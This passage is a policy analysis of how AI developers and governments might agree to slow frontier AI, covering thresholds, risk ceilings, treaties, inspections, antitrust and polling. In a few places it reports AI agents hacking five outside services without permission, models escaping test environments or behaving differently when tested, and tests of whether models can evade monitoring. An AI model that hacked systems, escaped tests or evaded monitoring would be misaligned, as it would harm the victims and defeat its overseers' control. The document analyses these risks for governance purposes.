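- Seven of ten did so after learning that it was between $108 and $132.

The difference between three groups and seven is not statistically significant, but the narrow warning significantly raised contributions in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that received it contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

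These experiments are good evidence that people respond to whether their own contribution is likely to matter. The exact ranges don't apply to AI, because the students knew the costs, faced the same incentives and had no doubt that the loss was real. An uncertain threshold can still help. In the research that Hurlstone and colleagues review, people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

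### What the temperature targets achieved

Governments have tried to give climate policy a threshold. In 2009 they recognised a limit of 2°C of warming, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement they promised to stay well below 2°C and to try to stay below 1.5°C. There was little research on the 1.5°C limit at the time, according to *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World*. A scientific panel called the evidence for it "less robust" but recommended aiming as low as possible. The limit entered the agreement after difficult negotiations.

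The 1.5°C target gave everyone the same number to measure progress against. Chatham House's *Global warming* credits the target with giving climate politics a clearer focus, but finds little consensus on the policies that could meet it. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates every year how far countries are from the target. According to the latest UNEP summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to follow the best path still available. Countries' new pledges would cut them by 11–15% if fully carried out.

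Events since the targets were set have followed much the same pattern as the experiments with an uncertain threshold. The goal is to limit warming to 1.5°C, but countries' commitments put the world on course for 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), and current policies lead to 2.8°C. UNEP also reports progress since 2015, with solar and wind power growing faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. It is hard to say how much the targets contributed to this, since solar panels were becoming cheaper anyway.

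A temperature target doesn't specify how much each country must do, so a country can support the 1.5°C target and blame the others when the world misses it. The chip game did not have this weakness.

Many people also took the number to be a threshold for sudden catastrophe. The geographer Mike Hulme told Grist that the world will not fall off a cliff at 1.5°C, 2°C or 2.5°C, and called thinking in deadlines "pernicious". Andrew Weaver, a climate scientist quoted by Fortune (2026), made a similar point and added that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage. People who believe in such a threshold may give up once they think the world has crossed it, or ignore the next warning when nothing dramatic happens.

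This became a practical problem in 2026, when UNEP concluded that a temporary breach of 1.5°C was "inevitable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, described the goal as "no longer viable" in the headline of *Climate* (2026). A few weeks earlier, UNEP's head had told reporters that 1.5°C was "still the goal". UNEP now measures progress against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. This goal is sensible but harder to explain than a single limit.

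AI may differ from the climate in having a real threshold for catastrophe, if people can permanently lose control of an AI system. But nobody knows how capable a system would have to be for this to happen, so a promise not to build uncontrollable AI would leave developers in the same position as the students who didn't know how many chips they needed. Developers could instead agree on a visible limit short of the suspected danger. Such a limit is useful only if somebody can measure it, the parties accept whoever judges compliance, and each developer can see that its own conduct matters.

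### Red lines

A red line forbids a behaviour whatever its benefits. For example, developers could agree that no AI system may break into other people's computers without permission. Investigators can often establish that a break-in has happened, because it leaves victims and records, and they can usually trace it to one developer. OpenAI's agents clearly crossed such a line in July 2026, when they hacked five outside services. A developer can also see that its own conduct matters, because whether its systems cross the line doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

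The main weakness of a red line is that people may discover a breach only after the harm is done. Testing can reveal some dangerous behaviour earlier, but a model that behaves well in a test may not do so elsewhere. Some red lines are also too vague for people to judge whether they have been crossed. A ban on deception, for instance, could cover anything from flattery to hiding evidence of an attack.

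Developers and governments should also avoid describing a red line as a point of no return unless it is one. The July attack caused no catastrophe, so anyone who had predicted one would have lost credibility. It is safer to treat a breach as a reason to stop and investigate, as OpenAI did.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to attack well-defended computer networks without help, at which a developer must take extra precautions or stop. Testers can look for the ability before anyone misuses it, so a threshold can give earlier warning than a red line. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Evidence that a model had reached it contributed to the company's two-week pause in training.

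Companies currently write most of these thresholds and judge their own models against them, so they have a reason to doubt evidence that would force them to stop. Independent judges would have less reason to doubt such evidence but, like Anthropic, would sometimes be unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

It is easier to judge whether a model has reached a threshold score on a specified test than whether it "substantially helps an attacker". The experiments suggest that this precision could make cooperation easier. But a precise score can be a poor measure of danger, and a developer might train its model to score just below the threshold. Developers would need to keep some test questions secret and replace them as models improve.

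A developer can see whether its own model has crossed the threshold, but may doubt that stopping would help if a rival already has an equally capable model. The threshold therefore has to apply to every frontier developer. The shared goal must also include a required response to crossing the threshold, because a developer could otherwise announce that it had crossed it and carry on.

### A ceiling on estimated risk

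A risk ceiling limits the danger directly. The AI Futures Project has proposed that no frontier company run more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe in any month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could enforce such a ceiling without delaying any advance in capability by more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

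Gan starts from the same scenario as the work on racing, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The ceiling on risk is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. With no safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if developers put all their compute into safety, this would take about 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes.

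The regulator has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, that is too little time for any rule to keep both promises. If it is at least 69% as productive, a developer can keep both by spending a year only on safety research and then following its original path. The chance of catastrophe would then be no more than about 8%, but customers would get no service for 30 months. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether both promises can be kept, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

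A risk ceiling for each company makes its own conduct matter, because it can exceed the limit however careful its rivals are. The greatest difficulty is measurement, since assessors would have to estimate the risk itself. If one assessor put it at 0.3% a month and another at 3%, they would disagree about whether the company had broken a 1% limit. A company that could choose its assessor might pick the more lenient one.

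Small monthly risks also add up. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%, and with ten companies it would be about 70%. In Gan's scenario, if all three companies stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than the 75% at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. Gan suggests a limit on total risk over the whole period would give a firmer guarantee. Governments would still have to divide that total among developers, or each developer could hope to use more than its share.

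Limits on compute are easier to check, but their effect on danger is less certain. One rule that Gan studies reserves 70% of a developer's compute for customers and 25% for safety research. If safety research achieved nothing, such a rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because developers would spend longer operating dangerous models.

### A rule that capability must not outrun safety

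Another possible goal is not to build more capable systems until developers know how to control them. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold is a simple version of this. Gan's model allows an exact version, in which a developer must already have enough safety knowledge at each level of capability to stay under the risk ceiling.

Real developers have no common unit for comparing safety with capability, so the rule would have to specify evidence instead. Before training a more capable model, for example, a developer might have to show that independent testers had tried and failed to make its current model evade monitoring. The testers would need access to the model and freedom to report any evasion. Each developer would then know what it had to do, and the rule would have no deadline after which it could seem obsolete. But what counts as enough evidence can become negotiable, and companies can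 label capability research as safety research.

The rule also has to apply early. In Gan's scenario, if development continues at full speed, danger exceeds the ceiling only after 13 months, and three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. Pausing for a year at the start and moving the compute for capability research to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The same kind of pause would do more harm than good if it began after about month 17, because the existing model would already be so dangerous. Developers that waited for an obvious emergency could therefore miss the best time to stop.

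### Making each party's restraint matter

These goals work better together. A capability threshold can show when a developer needs to stop, and a requirement for evidence can show when it may continue. Rough estimates of risk can help decide how strict both should be, while red lines cover behaviour that testing failed to predict. The goal could then read: *no developer trains a system beyond an agreed level of capability until independent assessors accept its evidence that it can control the systems it already has*.

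Under this wording, each developer knows what to do but may still think that its own restraint would change little. The parties could address this by agreeing that the rule takes effect only once all of them accept it. In the five-party example with an unknown threshold, a party that holds back on its own would lose 10 and gain 5. If its refusal would stop the whole agreement, it would lose 10 and gain 25 by accepting, so it accepts. This works only if the party believes that the others would not go ahead without it. Requiring unanimous acceptance also lets any party that prefers to race block the rule.

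Once the rule was in force, a party could save 10 by secretly breaking it and add only 5 to its expected loss. If the others noticed and broke the rule too, the first party would lose protection worth 25 to save the same 10. Each party's reason to comply would therefore depend on how likely the others were to notice a breach.

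## Agreements between companies and between states

A developer that secretly breaks an agreement avoids the cost of restraint and gets ahead of the rivals that keep their word. To change this incentive, an agreement has to meet four requirements:

1. It covers every party that matters. Otherwise a developer outside the agreement can take the lead while those inside hold back.
2. It limits whatever wins the race. If developers compete on capability, a rule about something else leaves them with as much reason to hurry as before.
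3. The parties can detect a breach while they still have time to respond.
4. Leaving or cheating costs a party more than it gains.

The third and fourth requirements depend on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma table at the start, a developer gains 1 by going fast while its rival is careful. A penalty of 2 for going fast would deter the developer only if it expected to incur the penalty more than half the time.

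### Treaties that enforce themselves

There is no world government to make countries keep their promises, so Barrett argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Its own terms must leave no country better off by staying out, leaving or cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same standard to a pause in AI development.

A simple version of Barrett's theory shows how hard it is for states to cooperate. Suppose each of 20 countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10 to itself, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all 20 cut, each has a net gain of 50, but a country that cuts alone has a net loss of 7.

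Four countries could form a stable agreement. Each would gain 12 for a cost of 10, leaving it 2 better off. If one left, the other three would gain only 9 each for the same cost, so they would stop cutting too, and the country that left would lose its 2. A fifth country would be 5 better off inside the agreement but 12 better off outside it, so the agreement stops at four members, although all 20 countries would be far better off if everyone joined. The members could threaten to stop cutting whenever anyone stays out, but nobody would believe them, because stopping would hurt the members themselves.

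The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade to solve this problem. Members stopped trading the chemicals, and products that contained them, such as refrigerators, with countries outside the treaty. In the example, suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for every member that restricts trade with it. With ten members, an outsider loses 5 in trade but saves 7 by not cutting, so it stays out. With 15 members it loses 7.5, so it joins, and each new member increases the loss for countries still outside. The trade restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with a tipping point, which also explains why a treaty might take effect only once enough countries have joined. To take effect, the protocol required at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

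A treaty's trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so they work only if its members are willing to enforce them. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a reason to enforce them, because the restrictions discouraged manufacturers from moving to countries outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It also helped that a small number of companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, that substitutes soon became available, and that richer members compensated poorer ones.

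The Paris climate agreement has nearly as many members, partly because it requires much less of them. Each country writes its own pledge and must report its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the pledge or leaving. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026 without losing any trade. The agreement therefore meets the first requirement and, through its reporting rules, part of the third, but it does little to disadvantage countries that cheat or leave.

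The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and an AI agreement could do the same with chips. A few companies make the most advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them, so members could refuse to sell either to a country that stayed out. But the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, so a threat to withhold them would have little force there. An offer to relax the restrictions might give China a better reason to join.

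### What companies have proposed and signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement soon had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped with the wording and called pacing "in everyone's interest", according to Axios.

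The statement's signatories called for an agreement, but the statement bound nobody, and they could not commit their companies. They were right to ask for an international framework, which is the first requirement, because a purely American one would leave out the Chinese developers.

Amodei went further on 12 September and called for companies to slow down immediately. He cited the July attack by OpenAI's agents and warned that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and he urged other companies to do the same and to agree on common safety standards. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman also agreed and promised similar oversight.

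Their agreement is encouraging but commits them to little, since none of the three named a speed or a date. The promise of outside evaluators was more concrete. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access and that it could not veto their reports, although it could require narrow redactions. Evaluators inside a company can discover a secret model much sooner than its rivals could, which helps with the third requirement, but only at companies that admit them.

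The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it expects of each company:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment
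- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

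Gan used the model of three racing developers to estimate how much an accord like this could achieve. It can reduce danger by leading companies to do more safety work, so Gan raised every developer's safety share and let them choose their own speed:

| Share of compute for safety | Share that racing developers put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
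|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Even a fivefold increase in the share of compute devoted to safety leaves the race with a more than 50% chance of catastrophe. The rebound effect cancels part of the gain, and the accord does not reduce the advantage of being first. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still let each company choose how fast it develops AI.

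The model probably underestimates this effect. In the last row, racing developers have stopped serving customers altogether, which real companies could hardly afford. If they raced less hard, the extra safety work would do more good. Gan also doesn't model how well auditors and board committees do their jobs. An auditor who noticed that an AI system could escape its test environment might prevent an accident that no amount of general safety research would have prevented.

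### Would a slowdown be a cartel?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. If the largest AI companies agreed to delay their next models, they could save billions of dollars on research while customers kept paying for the current ones. They might therefore want a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration means building barriers that keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley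 and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse".

The two requests are less contradictory than Ferguson suggests. A company that feared a catastrophe but would lose out by slowing down alone would want its rivals bound by any available means, whether a law or a private agreement. Unfortunately, a company that wanted a cartel would make the same requests.

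In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public statements of agreement, like those that followed Amodei's proposal, could become evidence in such a case.

Lawyers disagree in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) about whether a safety agreement needs an antitrust exemption. One side argues that existing law can distinguish a genuine, narrow safety agreement from a cartel. American courts judge many joint research projects and technical standards by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan sees a case for treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but says the model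 doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless.

An agreement meant to stop a race would be harder to defend in court than a shared test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to careless work and endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The argument that racing makes AI companies careless has much the same form.

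The safest way around this is for a government to set the limit. Companies can lobby together for a law, and obey it, without breaking antitrust rules. A law would also cover companies that refused to join a private agreement, and officials could penalise companies that broke the law. But a government that opposes regulation won't pass one. Congress could instead grant an antitrust exemption that covers only dangerous kinds of research, requires government officials to attend the meetings, and has an end date.

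In August 2026, the White House met the largest AI companies to settle a voluntary framework for frontier models, and smaller laboratories were unhappy that the rules stayed private (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Rules that large companies help to write may favour them over smaller competitors. A $10 million audit, for example, would be a minor expense for Google but could ruin a start-up.

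Whether an agreement protects the leading companies depends a lot on what it restricts. Expensive audits and licences make it harder for new companies to enter. A ceiling on capability does almost the opposite, because the leaders have to stop at the ceiling while everyone below it can catch up. A slowdown that applied only above the ceiling, with audits whose cost depended on a company's size, would help the leaders much less than the exemption's critics fear, so the leaders would also have less reason to support it.

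### What governments have agreed

Contacts between the United States and China had produced no limit on frontier AI by late November 2026. The two countries moved further apart at that summer's international meetings, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The United States took part in one of them only at working level, through a White House adviser. Consultations before that meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank help with building countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A treaty that restrained governments and offered them nothing in return would therefore have trouble attracting members.

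On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The Chinese government may be more worried about AI than before. The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This makes a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe more plausible, but publishing a warning is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

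Smaller groups of countries have gone ahead without the United States and China. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign either.

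Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The four requirements give the following picture:

| | Covers every party that matters | Limits capability | Detects breaches in time | Makes leaving costly |
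|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | No, only individuals signed | No, but asks for the means to do so | No | No |
| Amodei's proposal | Partly, since OpenAI and xAI agreed in principle | In aim, but without a number | Partly, through outside evaluators | No |
| White House accord | Leading American developers only | No | Partly, through auditors | Only through reputation |
| Paris Call | No | No | Partly, through incident alerts and some testing | No |
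| Guterres's proposal | Yes, if countries accept it | Undecided | Undecided, but calls for oversight | Undecided |

No agreement between companies or states yet limits AI capability in a way that anyone could enforce. The progress has been in detection, where companies have accepted more outside scrutiny than they did a year earlier. This helps prepare for a stronger agreement, since a limit does little good until someone can check compliance. But inspections alone don't slow a race, and governments can spend years improving them without agreeing on a limit.

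### What inspectors could check

Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed proposal for a treaty with inspections. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited facilities.

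Chips are the easiest thing to count because they are physical objects. Only a few factories can make the best ones, so inspectors could compare the number produced with the number each country declares. Missing chips would be a warning sign long before anyone had trained a model with them. Chips that companies bought before the agreement would be harder to trace.

Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need as much electricity as a city and extensive cooling. Inspectors can find the buildings using satellites and estimate how heavily the machines inside are being used from power companies' records. A country could still spread its chips over many small sites or hide them in a military facility, but either approach would make training slower or more expensive, which would give inspectors more time.

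Training runs are harder to check because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing and a way to confirm that nobody had falsified them. They would also have to decide what counts as capability research, because a permitted safety experiment could produce a better training method.

Ideas are the hardest to control, because a small team with few chips can discover a more efficient algorithm, and a spy can copy a finished model onto portable drives. If algorithms keep improving during a pause, the same number of hidden chips becomes more dangerous every year, and inspectors may have to look for smaller and smaller facilities.

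The United States and the Soviet Union verified limits on nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. Gan notes that an American assessment of one such treaty treated verification as three separate tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. An AI treaty would need all three. For example, finding 1,000 undeclared chips is useful to a country only if it knows whether that many chips matter and can respond before they finish the computation they are being used for.

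Inspections can also make a country less safe. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. For example, inspectors who find out where a rival keeps its chips would know what to sabotage in a war. Gan's model includes the financial cost of monitoring but not this danger.

### Why a pause becomes harder to police

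*Agreements Have a Clock* asks how long two countries could maintain a pause if either could secretly resume. One country is six months behind the other. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs longer than its original lag to catch up. In a simplified version where the follower's own research proceeds at a steady speed,

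catch-up time = lag × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion provides about 80% of the progress, u is about 3.9, and a lag of six months becomes a catch-up time of 12 months.

The leader has this catch-up time to discover a secret project and respond. During a pause, the visible gap stays the same but both countries keep installing chips. A secret project that starts later in the pause has more compute, so it catches up sooner. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years.

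Gan then calculates whether the countries would still want the agreement. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out while the other keeps waiting. A cheat that inspectors catch in time gets only 1.0, because the other country starts racing again. If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating doesn't pay when

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that p has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Deterrence therefore doesn't require inspectors to catch every cheat. But a government might not accept a treaty under which two thirds of secret projects would succeed, even if its rival had no incentive to start one.

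Inspectors with less time need to search harder to have the same chance of success, and this costs money. Gan assumes that inspections lead to a discovery at an average rate of m per month, which gives a 32% chance within a window of w months when m = 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than that:

| Months into the pause | Window for catching a secret project | Payoff from cooperating, after the cost of monitoring |
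|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the countries stop wanting the agreement once the window is shorter than about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would think it worthwhile.

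Halving the cost of monitoring delays this date to month 31.8, and doubling the cost means that the countries never agree. If the leader needs two months to restart its own research after discovering cheating, the date moves earlier, to month 10.9. If both countries also promise to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. The window shrinks only because compute grows, so a treaty that also limited the number of chips could stop it from shrinking in this model.

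A closely matched rival would catch up much sooner. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and doesn't depend on diffusion would take 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's baseline cost the countries would never reach an agreement. If the two start level, whoever cheats takes the lead immediately, and monitoring can deter cheating only if a small lead isn't decisive. Chinese developers have been closing the gap with American ones, so delaying an agreement may make it harder to enforce.

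The exact dates are much less reliable than the direction of these effects. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, assuming a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. The results change a lot if the danger at full speed is 75%, the figure used in Gan's other work. A race from the beginning of the pause would then have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race too. The follower would know this, so the leader's threat to resume would not deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes less likely to end in catastrophe and the threat becomes more believable, but the agreement lasts only until month 10.4.

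If a race at full speed has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain less from cooperating. They would abandon the agreement almost immediately at the baseline cost of monitoring, and after 5.3 months at half that cost. Cheap monitoring therefore matters more if governments think the danger is moderate.

The model may also overestimate how much the follower would gain by cheating. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day and the leader did nothing in response for the full 36 months of the planned pause, the follower would overtake the leader's frozen models. But its research would then be slow because it would have nobody to learn from, and the leader would still finish the race first, in month 39.6. Cheating would benefit the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could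 use it to attack the leader's computer networks.

### The case against a treaty

Countries have cheated on important treaties and got away with it for years. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. An AI treaty could include inspections, but a hidden AI project might need fewer people and leave less physical evidence than a weapons factory. Secrecy is also easier in a country without a free press or independent courts, so the more open country might keep its promise while the other cheated.

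This objection is stronger against a long pause between near equals than against an agreement that the parties review often and can leave openly when inspectors find something suspicious. Countries don't need to trust each other if each can see enough to respond in time, but nobody has yet shown that inspectors could detect a well-hidden AI project that quickly.

A slowdown could also let a rival take the lead. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of this concern. In his own call for a slowdown, he warned that not building AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". If the winner could permanently dominate every other country, a government might reasonably accept some risk of catastrophe to prevent its rival from winning.

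Gan finds that national rules can make the world less safe when a foreign rival keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if it has no rival. With a rival that races and does half as much to improve safety, the same ceiling raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling delays the leader near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous. This lets the rival catch up, and its systems are just as capable but less safe.

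This is a good argument against badly designed national limits, but a country can do better without a treaty than these figures suggest. If the leader spread its slowdown over the whole period, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the worldwide chance of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 41%, and the leader would stay ahead. A 12-month pause by the leader alone would lower the chance to 29%, although the follower would have caught up by the end. The same pause by both countries would lower it only slightly further, to 27%.

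In the model, a treaty helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. If both countries stopped for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 7%. But this figure assumes that the first country to finish makes the world safe from the other's AI. If the second country carried on to the end at its own risk, the chance would be 79% even with the 24-month pause. A treaty would therefore also have to settle what each country may do after the pause, when both would have many more chips and could advance faster.

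The third objection is that people would have to wait longer for the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 3 million deaths that could have been prevented. If it could prevent nearly all of them, a year's delay would be one of the deadliest decisions in history. Most of the people who died waiting would never have agreed to the delay.

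A catastrophe that killed everyone would end about 8 billion lives. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.04 percentage points, assuming AI could prevent 5% of deaths, or about 0.75 points, assuming it could prevent all of them. Delay easily meets that threshold if the danger is anywhere near the levels in Gan's scenarios and safety researchers use the time well. Someone who thinks the total danger is below 1%, or that researchers would learn little by waiting, could reasonably conclude that it doesn't.

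A treaty could reduce the delay to AI's benefits by restricting only the most capable new systems. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, and developers could make those models cheaper and more reliable with the compute they would otherwise use to build more capable ones. Benefits that depend on much more capable AI would still be delayed.

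## How public expectations reach developers

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but no government has put an enforceable limit on AI capability. Such opinions change what developers do only if people act on them, for instance by voting, resigning or suing.

### Opinion, expectation and norm

An opinion is what someone thinks, such as that AI companies should slow down. It becomes an expectation when the person will hold somebody to it. Voters who want safety rules have an expectation if they would abandon a senator for opposing those rules, but only an opinion if they vote on the price of food. A norm exists when each party believes the others will hold it to a standard. Executives might see nothing wrong with skipping a safety test and still run it, because they believe their staff, other companies and governments would penalize them for skipping it.

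Public expectations affect a race by changing its payoffs. If going fast while its rival was careful lowered a developer's payoff by 2, because public anger lost it staff and contracts, the prisoner's dilemma in the first payoff table would become the coordination game in the second. If the public also punished developers when both went fast, each would get −1 instead of 1. That is worse than the 0 it would get by being careful alone, so being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

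People often judge a company by comparing it with its competitors, so they may blame nobody when the whole industry skips the same precaution. In that case developers still have to trust one another.

### What people tell pollsters

In September 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast in their country, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel. Answers were similar in February, when 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did.

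*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five surveys because wording can change the answers. Each survey used a random sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults, and in each one more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. For example, when Pew asked in June how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited was only about two to one.

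In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. Because the question was about a possibility, a person could be somewhat concerned and still think the danger was remote.

Anthropic's (2026) first Public Record survey, which covered 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, gave a very different impression. It listed 20 possible harms and asked people which ones concerned them personally and how much. Job loss came first, with 64% at least somewhat worried. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, with 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

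The two results are compatible. Someone may agree that AI could threaten humanity when a pollster raises the subject, but still worry more about their job. The surveys were also ten months apart, and Anthropic's respondents came from an online panel that people sign up for. Roser left such panels out because they can be badly biased, and a sample of 52,000 doesn't correct that bias. Still, Quinnipiac's poll gives some support to Anthropic's finding that people worry more about misuse than about rogue AI. In it, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

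The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 seems to have changed general views of AI very little. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September.

### Whether the concern survives a cost

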